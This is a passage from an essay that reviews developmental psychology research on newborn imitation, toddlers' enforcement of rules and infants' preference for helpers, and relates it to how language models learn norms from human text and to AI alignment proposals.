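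The objection has a limit, because children also grow up surrounded by the products of other people's priors. A girl hears her father complain about queue-jumpers much as a model reads such complaints. If a general learner can pick up resentment of cheats this way, she might too, even if her distant ancestors needed built-in priors before there was anyone to copy. The success of language models therefore counts against the strong claim that no amount of experience could teach norms to a learner without such priors, but it doesn't show that a childhood provides enough experience. Models read far more words than any child hears, including many explanations of rules that parents enforce just by saying "no".

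Leibo and colleagues' theory raises the same question about the first people to have norms. If everyone learns what is appropriate by completing patterns that others have set, something else must have started those patterns. Heyes would credit general learning and many generations of cultural evolution, while nativists would credit inherited mechanisms. A language model's behaviour can't show which explanation is right, because the model learns from text written by people who already had norms.

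The origin of these patterns matters much less for alignment. A developer who wants an assistant to return lost wallets doesn't need to know whether human honesty is inherited, as long as the model copies it reliably. Text may therefore give developers much of what Byrnes wants from a built-in social reward, without them having to work out how that reward works. This is the most persuasive part of the optimists' case, and it doesn't depend on shard theory being right about the brain.

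This argument depends on whether the behaviour a model copies from human text survives post-training, and on how the model handles situations the text doesn't cover. For instance, an AI assistant might run as a thousand copies at once, and one of them might promise a customer a refund. People have written a great deal about keeping promises, but hardly anything about whether one copy's promise binds the others. People would extend the norm to this case using their own priors, and the model might reach a different answer using its own.

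## Whether newborns imitate

A language model copies human writing because it is trained to. Psychologists have argued for nearly fifty years about whether babies are born able to copy people or have to learn how. A baby who sees her mother's tongue come out can feel her own tongue but not see it, and she can't tell from looking at her mother which muscles to move. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. A baby a few days old has had almost no chance to learn the solution, so if she can imitate faces, she probably inherited the ability. That would be a real case of poverty of the stimulus, and it would give nativists an early social mechanism that experience could not have built.

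An inborn mechanism for imitation would not be specialised for norms. A newborn who copies someone sticking out their tongue doesn't know that anyone expects anything of her, and Sripada and Stich's model doesn't depend on her being able to do it. But influential theories treat imitation at birth as the foundation of later social understanding, and if children inherit that foundation, it is easier to believe that they inherit other social abilities too.

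### The 1977 experiment and its rivals

Until the 1970s, most psychologists followed Jean Piaget in thinking that babies develop facial imitation gradually over the first year. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old already imitated adults. In their first study, an adult showed six babies four gestures: sticking out his tongue, opening his mouth, pushing out his lips and moving his fingers one after another. Judges who saw only the video of the baby ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be copying each one, and did better than chance. In the second study, twelve babies each had a dummy in their mouth while the adult stuck out his tongue or opened his mouth. The adult then removed the dummy and kept a blank face for two and a half minutes. Babies stuck out their tongues more after seeing the adult do it, and opened their mouths more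 after seeing him open his.

Other laboratories soon tried to repeat this, with mixed results. Babies match tongue protrusion most reliably, and some critics think it is the only gesture they match. Copying many gestures would require some general solution to the correspondence problem, but a baby who only sticks out her tongue may be doing it for another reason.

*Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes two such reasons. The psychologist Moshe Anisfeld suggested that an approaching tongue looks like a nipple and triggers an inborn feeding response. This does not easily explain why the babies with dummies responded after the tongue had gone. Susan Jones proposed that young babies explore the world with their mouths, so they put out their tongues at anything that interests them. She found that they also do it in response to bright lights and music. If babies find a protruding tongue more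 interesting than an opening mouth, they will stick out their own tongues more at the tongue than at the mouth, which will look like imitation.

The response also fades by about the end of the second month, according to *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains*, a 2022 review. Researchers who think newborns imitate suggest that the maturing brain suppresses the response until the child can imitate on purpose. Critics think the early movements are part of the development of breathing and swallowing, and that real imitation begins later, through learning.

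### A test with eleven gestures

To tell imitation from general excitement, researchers need to know how often babies stick out their tongues at many other things. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, recruited 106 babies and visited them at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks. At each visit, an experimenter presented eleven displays for a minute each, alternating 15 seconds of action with 15 seconds of stillness. Four were silent faces (tongue out, mouth open, happy and sad), two were hand movements and three were sounds ("mmm", "eee" and a click). The last two were objects that moved somewhat like a face: a spoon sliding out of a tube and a box opening.

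The value of so many comparisons is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that babies never imitate but do stick out their tongues at expressive faces:

| What the baby sees | Tongue protrusions per minute (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tongue coming out | 6 |
| Happy face | 6 |
| Sad face | 6 |
| Mouth opening | 4 |
| Finger pointing | 2 |
| Box opening | 2 |

Babies stuck out their tongues 50% more often in response to a protruding tongue than to an opening mouth, but no more often than in response to a happy face. A researcher who used only the opening mouth as a control might therefore conclude that babies imitate.

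The real babies showed a similar pattern. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared the tongue display only with the opening mouth, the most common comparison in earlier studies, they found significant "imitation" at 1 week and 9 weeks. With the happy face as the control, they found no significant effect at any age. Over all four visits, babies stuck out their tongues more at the tongue display than at the hands, sounds and objects, but not significantly more than at the other three silent faces. For six of the nine gestures that babies could have copied, it made no difference which display they saw. Testing each gesture at each age separately gave 36 chances to find imitation. In 14 of these tests, babies made the gesture more often in response to the matching display than to at least one control, but in none of the 36 did they make it significantly more often than in response to all ten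 controls.

Oostenbroek and colleagues had expected to find imitation and hoped to learn whether it predicted later development. Virginia Slaughter, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that babies become more active when face to face with an adult but don't match what the adult does. This doesn't fully explain the results, since the faces that made sounds were also active, yet babies stuck out their tongues less often in response to them.

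### The dispute over the reanalysis

Thirteen researchers who thought that newborns do imitate responded with *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* (Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, 2018), which listed eleven flaws in the study's design. They argued that eleven minutes of changing displays would tire a newborn and that one gesture's effects might carry over to the next. Some gestures were impossible to copy, because a newborn's vocal tract can't produce "eee". The adult demonstrated each gesture for at most 30 seconds, while an older review had found imitation in every study that demonstrated a gesture for at least 60 seconds and in only 31% of those that did so for 40 seconds or less. Some babies were drowsy, and all were balancing on an adult's lap instead of sitting in a padded seat. Only 25 of the 106 babies completed every display at every age.

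Meltzoff and colleagues also obtained the raw data and compared tongue protrusions in response to the tongue with the average across all ten controls. The difference was significant at every age. They measured its size as

$$d = \frac{\text{average response to the matching gesture} - \text{average response to the controls}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

and got values between 0.24 and 0.40, which psychologists consider fairly small. Among the 25 babies with complete data, the averages were 0.75 protrusions per 15 seconds for the tongue and 0.41 for the controls.

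This comparison can't distinguish a baby who copies tongues from one who responds to lively faces, because it averages the controls over boxes, fingers and faces. In the invented table, babies who never imitate stick out their tongues 6 times a minute when shown a tongue and 4 times a minute on average across the five controls, so the same analysis would wrongly indicate imitation.

But Meltzoff and colleagues are right that beating all ten controls is too strict a standard. Suppose babies do imitate tongue protrusion, and each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the comparisons were independent, all ten would succeed at any given age only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time, and there would be a 63% chance that they didn't all succeed at any of the four ages. The true chance of failure is somewhat lower, because all ten comparisons use the same responses to tongue protrusion and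 so aren't quite independent. Even so, the failure to beat every control is weak evidence that babies don't imitate tongue protrusion.

Meltzoff and colleagues also point out that 39 of the 40 comparisons went in the direction expected if babies imitate. At three of the four ages, babies stuck out their tongues more often at the tongue display than at any other, and at the fourth it ranked second. If babies reacted equally to the four silent faces, and each age were an independent test, a result at least this strong would occur about 2% of the time. So babies may well respond a little more to a tongue than to the other faces. This could be imitation, or babies could find the tongue the most interesting of the four.

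The original team replied in *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis* (Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues, 2018) that the comparison with an average is too lenient. The team had also argued in 2016 that anyone who still believes in newborn imitation must assume that babies stick out their tongues equally often at tongues and at happy faces but for different reasons, an assumption that would be very hard to test.

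The team then followed 71 of the babies to the age of 18 months to see whether early "imitators" became more sociable toddlers. It measured how well the toddlers copied actions with objects, followed another person's attention, imitated in time with a partner and recognised themselves in a mirror. Even with the lenient scoring, a baby's tongue-protrusion score predicted none of these, and the average correlation was 0.027, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

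This weakens the idea that newborn imitation is the foundation of social understanding more than it weakens the claim that newborns imitate. A baby's score at one visit hardly predicted the same baby's score at another, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.28. A measure that unstable can't predict much else, even if it detects real imitation.

### What the studies show together

*Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 336 effects from 33 samples of babies up to six weeks old. Most of the team had worked on the 2016 study, so they were not neutral, but their overall result favoured the opposing view that newborns imitate. Babies produced the matching gesture more than the control gesture, with a $d$ of 0.68 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.96.

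The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, so Davis and colleagues tested whether differences in method accounted for the variation. They chose 13 features that at least two earlier reviews had considered important. These included several of the alleged flaws in the 2016 study, such as the number of gestures, the time allowed for watching and responding, and the baby's position and alertness. None of the 13 had a significant effect on the size of the result.

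Results varied with the researchers' institution. Six of the sixteen research groups consistently found imitation, with average effects from 0.69 to 3.14, while the rest did not. The published record also looks selective. Many small studies found very large positive effects, but none found comparably large negative ones. Small samples should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern would be expected if researchers or journals had left disappointing results unpublished.

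Davis and colleagues see two possible explanations. Newborns may imitate only under conditions that some laboratories have learned to create but nobody has written down, or they may not imitate at all, and some laboratories' habits may produce false positives. The meta-analysis can't rule out the first explanation, partly because more than half the studies didn't report whether babies had seen the experimenter's face beforehand, which Meltzoff considers crucial. Its tests of whether methods affected the results were also limited, because it had only 33 samples and two-thirds of the effects came from the 2016 study. But an ability that only a few expert laboratories can elicit would be an odd foundation for everyday social life.

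Davis and colleagues give examples of how false positives could arise. In a pilot study that Meltzoff and Moore described in 1992, 48 babies saw one adult open his mouth and then another stick out his tongue, and often responded to the second adult with the first one's gesture. Meltzoff and Moore gave no figures and designed a new study, which produced the positive result they reported. Heimann and Tjus (2019) planned to divide their recordings into two equal periods but switched to three unequal ones, and the mouth-opening effect appeared in the middle one. In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) reported that 42 newborns copied gestures, including tongue and finger movements, but they set no fixed rule for when the adult should stop demonstrating. If the adult tends to stop just after a match, the count of matches will be too high.

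Newer studies have not settled the matter. Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 babies within three days of birth, 23 of them slightly premature. Observers who didn't know what each baby had seen scored the responses. Both the premature and the full-term babies stuck out their tongues more when they saw someone else do it. However, the experiment focused on tongues and opening mouths, and in the 2016 data babies stuck out their tongues more at a tongue than at an opening mouth, but not more than at a happy face. In *Neonatal mimicry of caregivers at home* (2025), parents made the gestures at home while a webcam filmed their babies. With 17 babies, the tongue results were about three times as likely if babies don't copy the gesture as if they do, and the mouth-opening results were inconclusive.

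By their due date, babies born very early have had weeks more experience of the world than full-term newborns. Koenig-Zores, Davy-Monteil and colleagues (2021), in *Very preterm infants displayed similar imitation skills to full-term infants*, found no advantage in imitation for the preterm babies at that age. If both groups were really imitating, this would suggest that the ability depends more on maturation than on practice. But the extra weeks in hospital may have involved little face-to-face play, and the groups would also look similar if both were only responding to interesting faces.

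ManyBabies, a group of laboratories, plans to repeat the original work with one standard method. This is the right test because it could show whether the effect depends on which researchers look for it. The evidence that newborns imitate anything other than sticking out the tongue is poor, and simpler explanations fit the tongue evidence about as well as imitation does, so nativists can't yet count imitation among the things that babies inherit.

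### How babies could learn to imitate

If newborns don't imitate, they must acquire the ability later, and Oostenbroek and colleagues put its first appearance at around six to eight months. Heyes has proposed that babies acquire it without any special mechanism, through what she calls associative sequence learning. In her account, the brain links the sight of an action to the command that produces it when the two reliably occur together. A baby who closes her hand sees it close, so the sight of any closing hand comes to activate her own closing movement, which later lets her copy someone else's.

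She can't watch her own face this way, but other people can show it to her. When she smiles, her father often smiles back, so she sees a smile while making one. Mirrors help too, and so do moments when something makes everyone laugh at once. What counts is how much more often the sight comes with the movement than without it. Learning theorists measure this as

$$\Delta P = P(\text{sees a smile} \mid \text{she smiles}) - P(\text{sees a smile} \mid \text{she doesn't smile})$$

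If her father smiled after 60% of her smiles but only 10% of the time otherwise, $\Delta P$ would be 0.5 and she should learn the link quickly. If he smiled constantly whatever she did, $\Delta P$ would be 0 and she would learn nothing about her own face from his smiles.

This theory predicts that people who repeatedly see one movement while making another should learn to do the opposite of imitating, and adults do. In 2007, Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement while people watched a hand. Normally, the muscle of the index finger twitches more when the person sees an index finger move than when they see a little finger move. The experimenters then trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After this training, the little finger's muscle responded more when people saw an index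 finger move. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* that similar training can strengthen, abolish or create links between seeing and making movements.

These results count against a fixed inborn mechanism, but a flexible inborn one could also respond to training. Evidence from infancy is more relevant to where the links come from. Richmond and colleagues describe a study in which babies showed more activity in movement areas of the brain while watching faces at nine months if their mothers had copied their expressions more at two months. In another, four-month-olds whose mothers often copied them were more likely to copy faces. *Origin of cultural learning*, a statement from LMU Munich, describes similar evidence from a study that followed children over time. Markus Paulus, one of its authors, concludes that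 the ability to imitate is itself "a product of cultural learning".

Parents and babies share genes, however, and a mother who copies her baby may have passed on an interest in faces that makes the baby copy her. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the experience at random. Richmond and colleagues gave parents of four-month-olds a toy book with a mirror and asked them to put their babies in front of it for about 20 minutes a day for two weeks. Other families got the same book with the mirror covered. Before and after the two weeks, the babies watched videos of other babies' faces while sensors recorded activity in their brains and facial muscles.

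Brain activity in movement areas increased more in the mirror group, as the theory predicts, but facial copying did not. Richmond and colleagues suggest that two weeks may be too short. The brain result is less secure than it looks because 34 of the 52 babies in that analysis had no usable recording from before the training, so the researchers gave each of them their group's average. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that experience builds the links, but it doesn't show that the links make a baby imitate.

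The associative account is therefore plausible but unproven. The "wealth of the stimulus" argument supports it, because babies' everyday lives readily provide the experience it requires. If ManyBabies found that newborns copy several different facial gestures, that would be strong evidence against the account. A small effect for tongue protrusion alone would be weak evidence against it, because a baby can respond to one gesture without a general ability to match other people's faces to its own.

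Imitation is also only the start of norm-following. Preschool children copy even the pointless steps in an adult's actions, and links between seeing an action and doing it can't by themselves explain why a child would think those steps matter.

### Imitation in a language model

Whatever is true of babies, a language model has imitation built in by its designers. Each prediction it makes in pretraining carries a penalty, called the loss:

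$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{the word the person wrote} \mid \text{the words before it})$$

If someone wrote "I'm so sorry" and the model gave "sorry" a probability of 20%, the loss on that word is 1.61. Raising the probability to 60% cuts the loss to 0.51. The model can reduce its average loss only by matching the distribution of what people write more closely. A baby might imitate because of an inborn mechanism, a learned link or the smiles it gets in response, but imitation is a model's only task in pretraining.

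A baby who imitates has to turn something she sees into something she does. Language models don't have this correspondence problem either, because they read and write in the same vocabulary. Psychologists therefore can't use the models' success at copying people to explain how babies solve it.

A learner trained by imitation may make a mistake that puts it in a situation its teachers never demonstrated. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations its teachers would have reached, its expected number of errors over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$ rather than $T\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to many more. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 50 steps, that is the difference between 0.05 errors and as many as 2.5. For example, if a model learns courtesy from office emails,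 its training data will include many apologies for late replies but few for deleting all of a colleague's files. Developers can reduce the problem by adding examples of recovery from mistakes, or by training the model on the results of its own actions.

The history of newborn imitation is also a reason for caution about copying human development more closely. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron argued that research on aligning AI with human values should rest on replicated psychology and neuroscience. They proposed an organised effort to identify the findings that matter most for AI safety and try to replicate them before anyone designs systems around them. Newborn imitation would have been a good candidate. When Oostenbroek and colleagues published their results, the claim had been in the literature for 39 years and had influenced work in robotics.

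Pretraining doesn't run this risk, because it makes models imitate people whether or not newborns do. Byrnes's proposal is more exposed to it, because a developer who built Approval Reward into a machine because people have it would be relying on a brain circuit that Byrnes himself calls speculative.

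## How early children treat behaviour as a rule

A child who copies a pointless step may only be imitating, but if she objects when someone else leaves it out, she seems to think it belongs there. Psychologists have therefore studied how young children react to other people's mistakes, which in Heyes's terms tests enforcement rather than compliance. Children pass versions of this test by the age of three, and to some extent by two. Whether this supports nativism depends on how much children could have learned by then.

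### Protesting at a puppet

In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds made-up games. In one, called "daxing", the player used a stick to push a block across a board and into a gutter. A puppet then asked to join in and got the block into the gutter by tipping the board instead. In control conditions, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it more often when it played wrongly, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. Heyes quotes a typical protest from experiments of this kind: "No, it does not go like this!"

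The control shows that the children weren't shouting just because the puppet did something odd. But the adult had introduced daxing as a game with a right way to play, so the children only had to apply a rule they had already been given.

In a 2011 experiment by Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, an adult showed three-year-olds new actions without saying how they should be done. Children treated an action as having a right way only if the adult seemed to know it already, rather than to be making it up on the spot. Whether the adult behaved like a teacher made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this experiment as evidence that children can learn about norms without anyone meaning to teach them.

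These results are hard to explain with the simplest part of Heyes's account, in which enforcement begins with a dislike of the unfamiliar. The actions were new to all the children, but whether they enforced them depended on the adult's manner. An experiment by the same three psychologists, published in 2012, is even harder to explain this way. Three-year-olds protested when someone from any group caused harm, but they protested at mistakes in a game only when the player came from their own group. If unfamiliar behaviour were all that upset them, an outsider's mistakes should have bothered them at least as much. Shyness towards outsiders can't be the reason, because the children objected when outsiders caused harm.

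Heyes could answer that children learn which people listen when corrected. A three-year-old may have found that her brother listens when she tells him how a game goes and that strangers don't. This is possible, but it assumes that toddlers learn in fair detail who responds to what.

The youngest children in Partington and colleagues' study mostly extended an unfamiliar rule to everyone, but they belonged to neither group in the study. A child may think a rule covers all the strangers on an island and still let foreigners play her own game differently.

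### One act can be enough

In 2016, Schmidt, Tomasello and two colleagues tested how little evidence three-year-olds need to infer a rule. An adult did something once, on purpose, without suggesting that it was the proper thing to do. When a puppet later did something different, children still protested. The psychologists called three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" because they so readily infer what everyone ought to do from what one person did.

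It looks as though the children must have added the rule themselves, since nothing in a single act distinguishes a rule from a whim. But one act is some evidence. Suppose there are ten things a person might do with an object. If a rule requires one of them, the adult will do it, and if there is no rule, the adult has a one in ten chance of doing it. For a child who began by thinking that one new object in ten comes with a rule,

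$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid \text{act})}{P(\text{no rule} \mid \text{act})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.1$$

After seeing the act once, a child should think it slightly more likely than not that there is a rule. If she had expected a rule for only one object in a hundred, she should put the chance at about 9%.

The children's behaviour requires a fairly strong expectation of rules, but that expectation need not be inherited. By the age of three, a child has come across cups, toothbrushes, scissors, light switches and car seats, and adults had a right way to use nearly all of them. A child with that experience might well expect there to be a right way to use the next object too. The experiment can't show whether children learned to expect rules or were born expecting them.

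### Copying steps that do nothing

In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. Some of the steps did nothing, which was obvious when the box was transparent. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees tended to skip the useless steps, but the children kept copying them, a behaviour psychologists call overimitation.

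Children might overimitate because they wrongly believe the steps help, because they want to get on with the adult, or because they think this is how the thing is done. All three explanations predict copying, so an experiment that only counts copied steps can't distinguish between them.

Children might copy an adult's unnecessary action because they think it is needed, because they want to please the adult, or because they treat it as a rule. In 2012, Ben Kenward tried to separate these explanations by testing whether children protest when someone else leaves the action out. He had 48 children, aged three and five, watch an adult perform tasks that included an unnecessary action. A puppet also watched, then did the task without that action. Most of the children protested, some of them in the language of rules. They protested even when the puppet had already reached the goal, which would be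 hard to explain if they thought the action was needed to reach it. Wanting to please the adult is also a poor explanation, because it gives children a reason to copy the adult but not to correct a puppet.

A year later, Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Rakoczy varied whether an adult presented the same sequence of actions as an activity with its own name or just as a way of getting a result. Children objected to a missing step more when it belonged to a named activity. If they had merely misunderstood how the apparatus worked, the name shouldn't have mattered.

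These experiments show that some overimitation involves a sense that there is a right way to act, but they don't show that the right way is always a social rule. The children in Kenward's study also protested when the puppet did something plainly ineffective, and Kenward pointed out that a child can decide an action is required before knowing whether the reason is custom or technique. An apprentice toolmaker, for example, has to copy some steps before she understands their purpose if she is to make good tools.

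According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the core of our norm psychology first evolved for passing on difficult manual skills such as toolmaking. On this view, children inherit an ability to learn the right way to do things, and they are using it for its original purpose when they insist on pointless steps. Its use for manners and morals would have come later.

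### From what is common to what is right

Children also draw rules from what most people do. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children aged 4 to 13 about groups whose members tended to behave in a certain way, such as listening to one kind of music. The behaviour was harmless and nobody had mentioned a rule, but the children disapproved of a member who preferred another kind of music. Heyes reports that they explained this with remarks such as "that's not allowed".

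Adults also blend what is common with what is good. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe found this in their "stagnar" experiment and again when they asked about everyday quantities. People's idea of a normal amount of television fell between the amount they thought average and the amount they thought ideal. In a survey of 30 European countries that Heyes cites, adults who thought a questionable act, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was more common also tended to think it more justifiable. The survey is weaker evidence, because people who approve of something may overestimate how many others do it.

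Heyes counts this confusion against Sripada and Stich's mechanism. She would expect it in a small child or an adult answering in a hurry, but not in considered judgments throughout life.

Roberts and colleagues found that disapproval of harmless nonconformity declined with age. A nativist could take this as evidence that the mechanism starts out too sensitive and experience corrects it. But Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that children and adults also disapproved of animals that were unusual for their species. The idea that selection favoured false alarms about rules doesn't explain this, because animals have no human rules to break. A general tendency to treat what is typical as proper fits the finding better.

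A general learner would have good reason to acquire this tendency, because what people commonly do is usually what they are supposed to do. Most of what a child sees everyone do at the table, for example, is also what her parents would insist on. The tendency may explain part of the protest at puppets, since a child who has seen a game played only one way has seen everyone play it that way. It can't explain all of the protest, because in the 2011 experiment the adult's manner changed how children treated an action even though they learned nothing about how many people perform it.

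### What a child has heard by the age of three

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on children enforcing rules before they have had enough information to learn how. One of the few attempts to count what toddlers hear suggests that they get a great deal of this information. Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 families in Kansas for an hour a month until the children turned three, and separated encouraging remarks from prohibitions such as "don't" and "stop that".

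| Families | Encouragements per hour | Prohibitions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 32 | 5 |
| Working-class | 12 | 7 |
| On welfare | 5 | 11 |

Hart and Risley assumed that a child is awake for about 5,200 hours a year. At 5 to 11 prohibitions an hour, she would hear between 26,000 and 57,000 a year. These figures are rough, because only six of the families were on welfare and parents may behave differently when recorded. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be about seven prohibitions a day.

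Children can learn little about what a rule covers from a bare "don't", but tone of voice gives them more information. Audun Dahl and colleagues reported in 2014 that mothers sounded angrier when their toddlers hurt other people and more frightened when the toddlers put themselves in danger. A child who noticed this could start to distinguish moral rules from safety rules without hearing either explained. Children also overhear comments about how their neighbours behave. Heyes adds that in many societies adults start teaching children in infancy to share and help, and that children practise both in play.

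Each time a father corrects his daughter by saying "no, not like that", he teaches her the rule and also shows her how a person who knows it treats someone who doesn't. The puppet experiments put her in his position, because she knows the game and the puppet is clumsy and new to it. Her protest, "it does not go like this", is the sort of thing people have been saying to her for two years.

All this means that children get rich input, but it doesn't prove that they learn enforcement from it. Comparing societies should help show whether they do. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies, large and small. Each child then watched another child who seemed to be breaking the rules. In every society, children stepped in more often than when the other child was playing correctly, but how often they did so varied, as did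 their verbal protests and their use of gestures and actions.

The universal part of children's enforcement is consistent with an inherited mechanism, but also with learning, since children everywhere grow up among people who correct them. The children were five to eight years old, too old to show how enforcement begins. The differences in style are more informative, because children probably learn these from the people around them.

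Overimitation varies more. In 2015, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett tested Aka hunter-gatherers and their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, in the Central African Republic. Among those who got a reward out of a box, 60% of Aka children, 15% of Ngandu children and 11% of Aka adults used their own method instead of copying the demonstration. None of the Western children of similar age in earlier work did so. By Heyes's test, a difference this large between neighbouring societies suggests cultural learning. The Aka adults' behaviour suggests that people can acquire the habit of overimitating later in life, so it need not come from a childhood instinct. But this is one experiment with one kind of puzzle, and Aka children may have found the situation stranger than the others did.

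### Helpers and hinderers

Three-year-olds have had too much experience to show whether norm-following is built in or learned, so psychologists have looked for something like moral judgment in babies. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. One character then pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down from above. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. When the characters pushed something that showed no sign of wanting to climb, babies had no preference.

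If this were a judgment that helping is good, it would be a very early one. Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2012. After reaching the top, the climber had bounced up and down, which babies enjoy watching. They might have liked the helper because it appeared just before the bouncing. In the simplest models of associative learning, each pairing changes the learner's liking $V$ for a character by

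$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

where $\lambda$ is how enjoyable the accompanying event is and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. If the bouncing is worth 1, the speed is 0.2 and $V$ starts at 0, six pairings raise the liking for the helper to 0.74. The hinderer, paired with nothing enjoyable, stays at 0.

This account predicts that babies will prefer whichever character comes before the bouncing. When Scarf and colleagues made the climber bounce after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies preferred the hinderer. Benton and Lapan later simulated such experiments with an artificial neural network, and Heyes cites their model as evidence that general associative learning could produce the original effect. She also cites recordings of brain activity suggesting that babies' preference for helpers depends on the same processes that lead them to approach or avoid objects.

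Hamlin replied in 2015 that the climber in Scarf's version hadn't looked steadily up the hill, so babies may not have realised it was trying to reach the top. She reported that babies preferred helpers when the climber kept looking at the top. By then many laboratories had found a preference for helpers, but others had not. One group ran the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of its 32 infants chose the helper.

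*Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2024) reports the largest test of whether babies prefer characters who help others to those who hinder them. ManyBabies, a network of laboratories, tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents and kept the data from 567. In the social condition, 49.3% chose the helper. In the control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

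About 380 of the babies were in the social condition, so the true rate of choosing the helper in this version of the experiment probably lies between 44% and 54%. If the rate had been 54% in 2007, the chance of at least 26 babies in 28 choosing the helper would have been about 1 in 100,000. The difference between the two results is therefore much larger than luck in sampling babies would explain. Something about the procedure must have mattered, either by bringing out a real preference or by creating a false one.

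Michael Frank, a psychologist who helped to found ManyBabies, argues in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) that both possibilities remain open. Every baby saw versions of the same standard videos, so testing a thousand babies can't rule out that the videos were poor, perhaps because they moved too fast. But Frank admits that this explanation isn't comforting either, because it would mean that a group of experts tried and failed to design a display that produced the effect.

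Hamlin worked on the replication herself, and Frank praises her for seeing it through even though it called some of her earlier work into question. She hasn't given up the idea. In *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, she discussed how to reconcile the failed replication with her newer results. She also said she had recently had trouble repeating classic findings in her laboratory, but not online.

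Those newer results come from babies with almost no experience. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested 90 babies about five days old in an Italian hospital. Each baby saw two looping cartoons side by side, both showing a pair of grey balls. In the first experiment, the first ball approached the second in one cartoon and backed away from it in the other. In the next two experiments, the second ball struggled to climb a slope, and the first pushed it up or down. In the controls, the second ball never moved by itself.

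| Experiment | Seconds looking at friendly event | Seconds looking at unfriendly event | Babies who looked longer at friendly event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach or avoid | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Control | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| Help or hinder | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Control | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
| Help or hinder, repeated | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

Hamlin, one of the researchers, told UBC Psychology in *Kindness counts* that the result "could be telling us something really important about human nature". It is the closest this area comes to a real case of poverty of the stimulus, since a five-day-old has almost certainly never seen anyone being helped up a hill. The team preregistered its plan for the third experiment, but the lead researcher changed universities before she could repeat the control.

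The groups were small, however, and in the second experiment the whole preference for helping came from the first minute, when the control babies preferred to watch the object go down. The cartoons also differ in how the climber moves. The helped climber continues in the direction it was already trying to go, while the hindered one reverses. Newborns might find the smoother movement easier to watch, and the control can't rule this out because its inert ball never tries to go anywhere. Geraci and colleagues accept that babies may be responding to how well the two agents' movements fit together, without making a moral judgment.

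It would also be strange for babies to have this preference at five days old and show no sign of it at six months. The different measures may explain this, since a baby can like watching an event without wanting to pick up a character from it. This also limits what the newborn result means, because babies can look longer at something without approving of it.

Even if other laboratories confirm the finding, it concerns a liking for certain interactions, and nobody in the cartoons requires or forbids anything. Almost every theory of norms could accommodate such a liking: Heyes could add it to her starter kit, Byrnes could treat it as an inherited social reward, and nativists could call it the seed of a moral sense. The earliest good evidence about norms themselves is still the protest of two- and three-year-olds, and it fits neither of the simplest theories. Children respond to an adult's manner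 and a player's group, so they are not reacting only to what is unfamiliar. They also learn readily from what is merely common, which a mechanism that dealt only in requirements would not explain. They may have learned what correction is from the thousands of corrections they have received. Or they may already have an early sense that there is a right way to do things together, as Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy propose. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to follow children from their first birthday and find out whether those who hear more corrections start correcting others sooner.

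## Whether infants read minds, and whether language models do

A girl who goes home in someone else's coat has stolen it if she knew whose it was, and made a mistake if she thought it was hers. Anyone judging her has to work out what she believed. Many judgments about norms therefore depend on mindreading, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people. In Heyes's theory, children build explicit thinking about norms partly out of mindreading. If babies inherit the ability to read minds, she would have to count one of her main ingredients as innate, though still not as specialised for norms.

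According to *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), adults judge people more by their intentions than by the outcomes of their actions, while young children often do the opposite when asked. The children may not yet understand what other people believe, or they may understand but find the questions hard.

### The false-belief task

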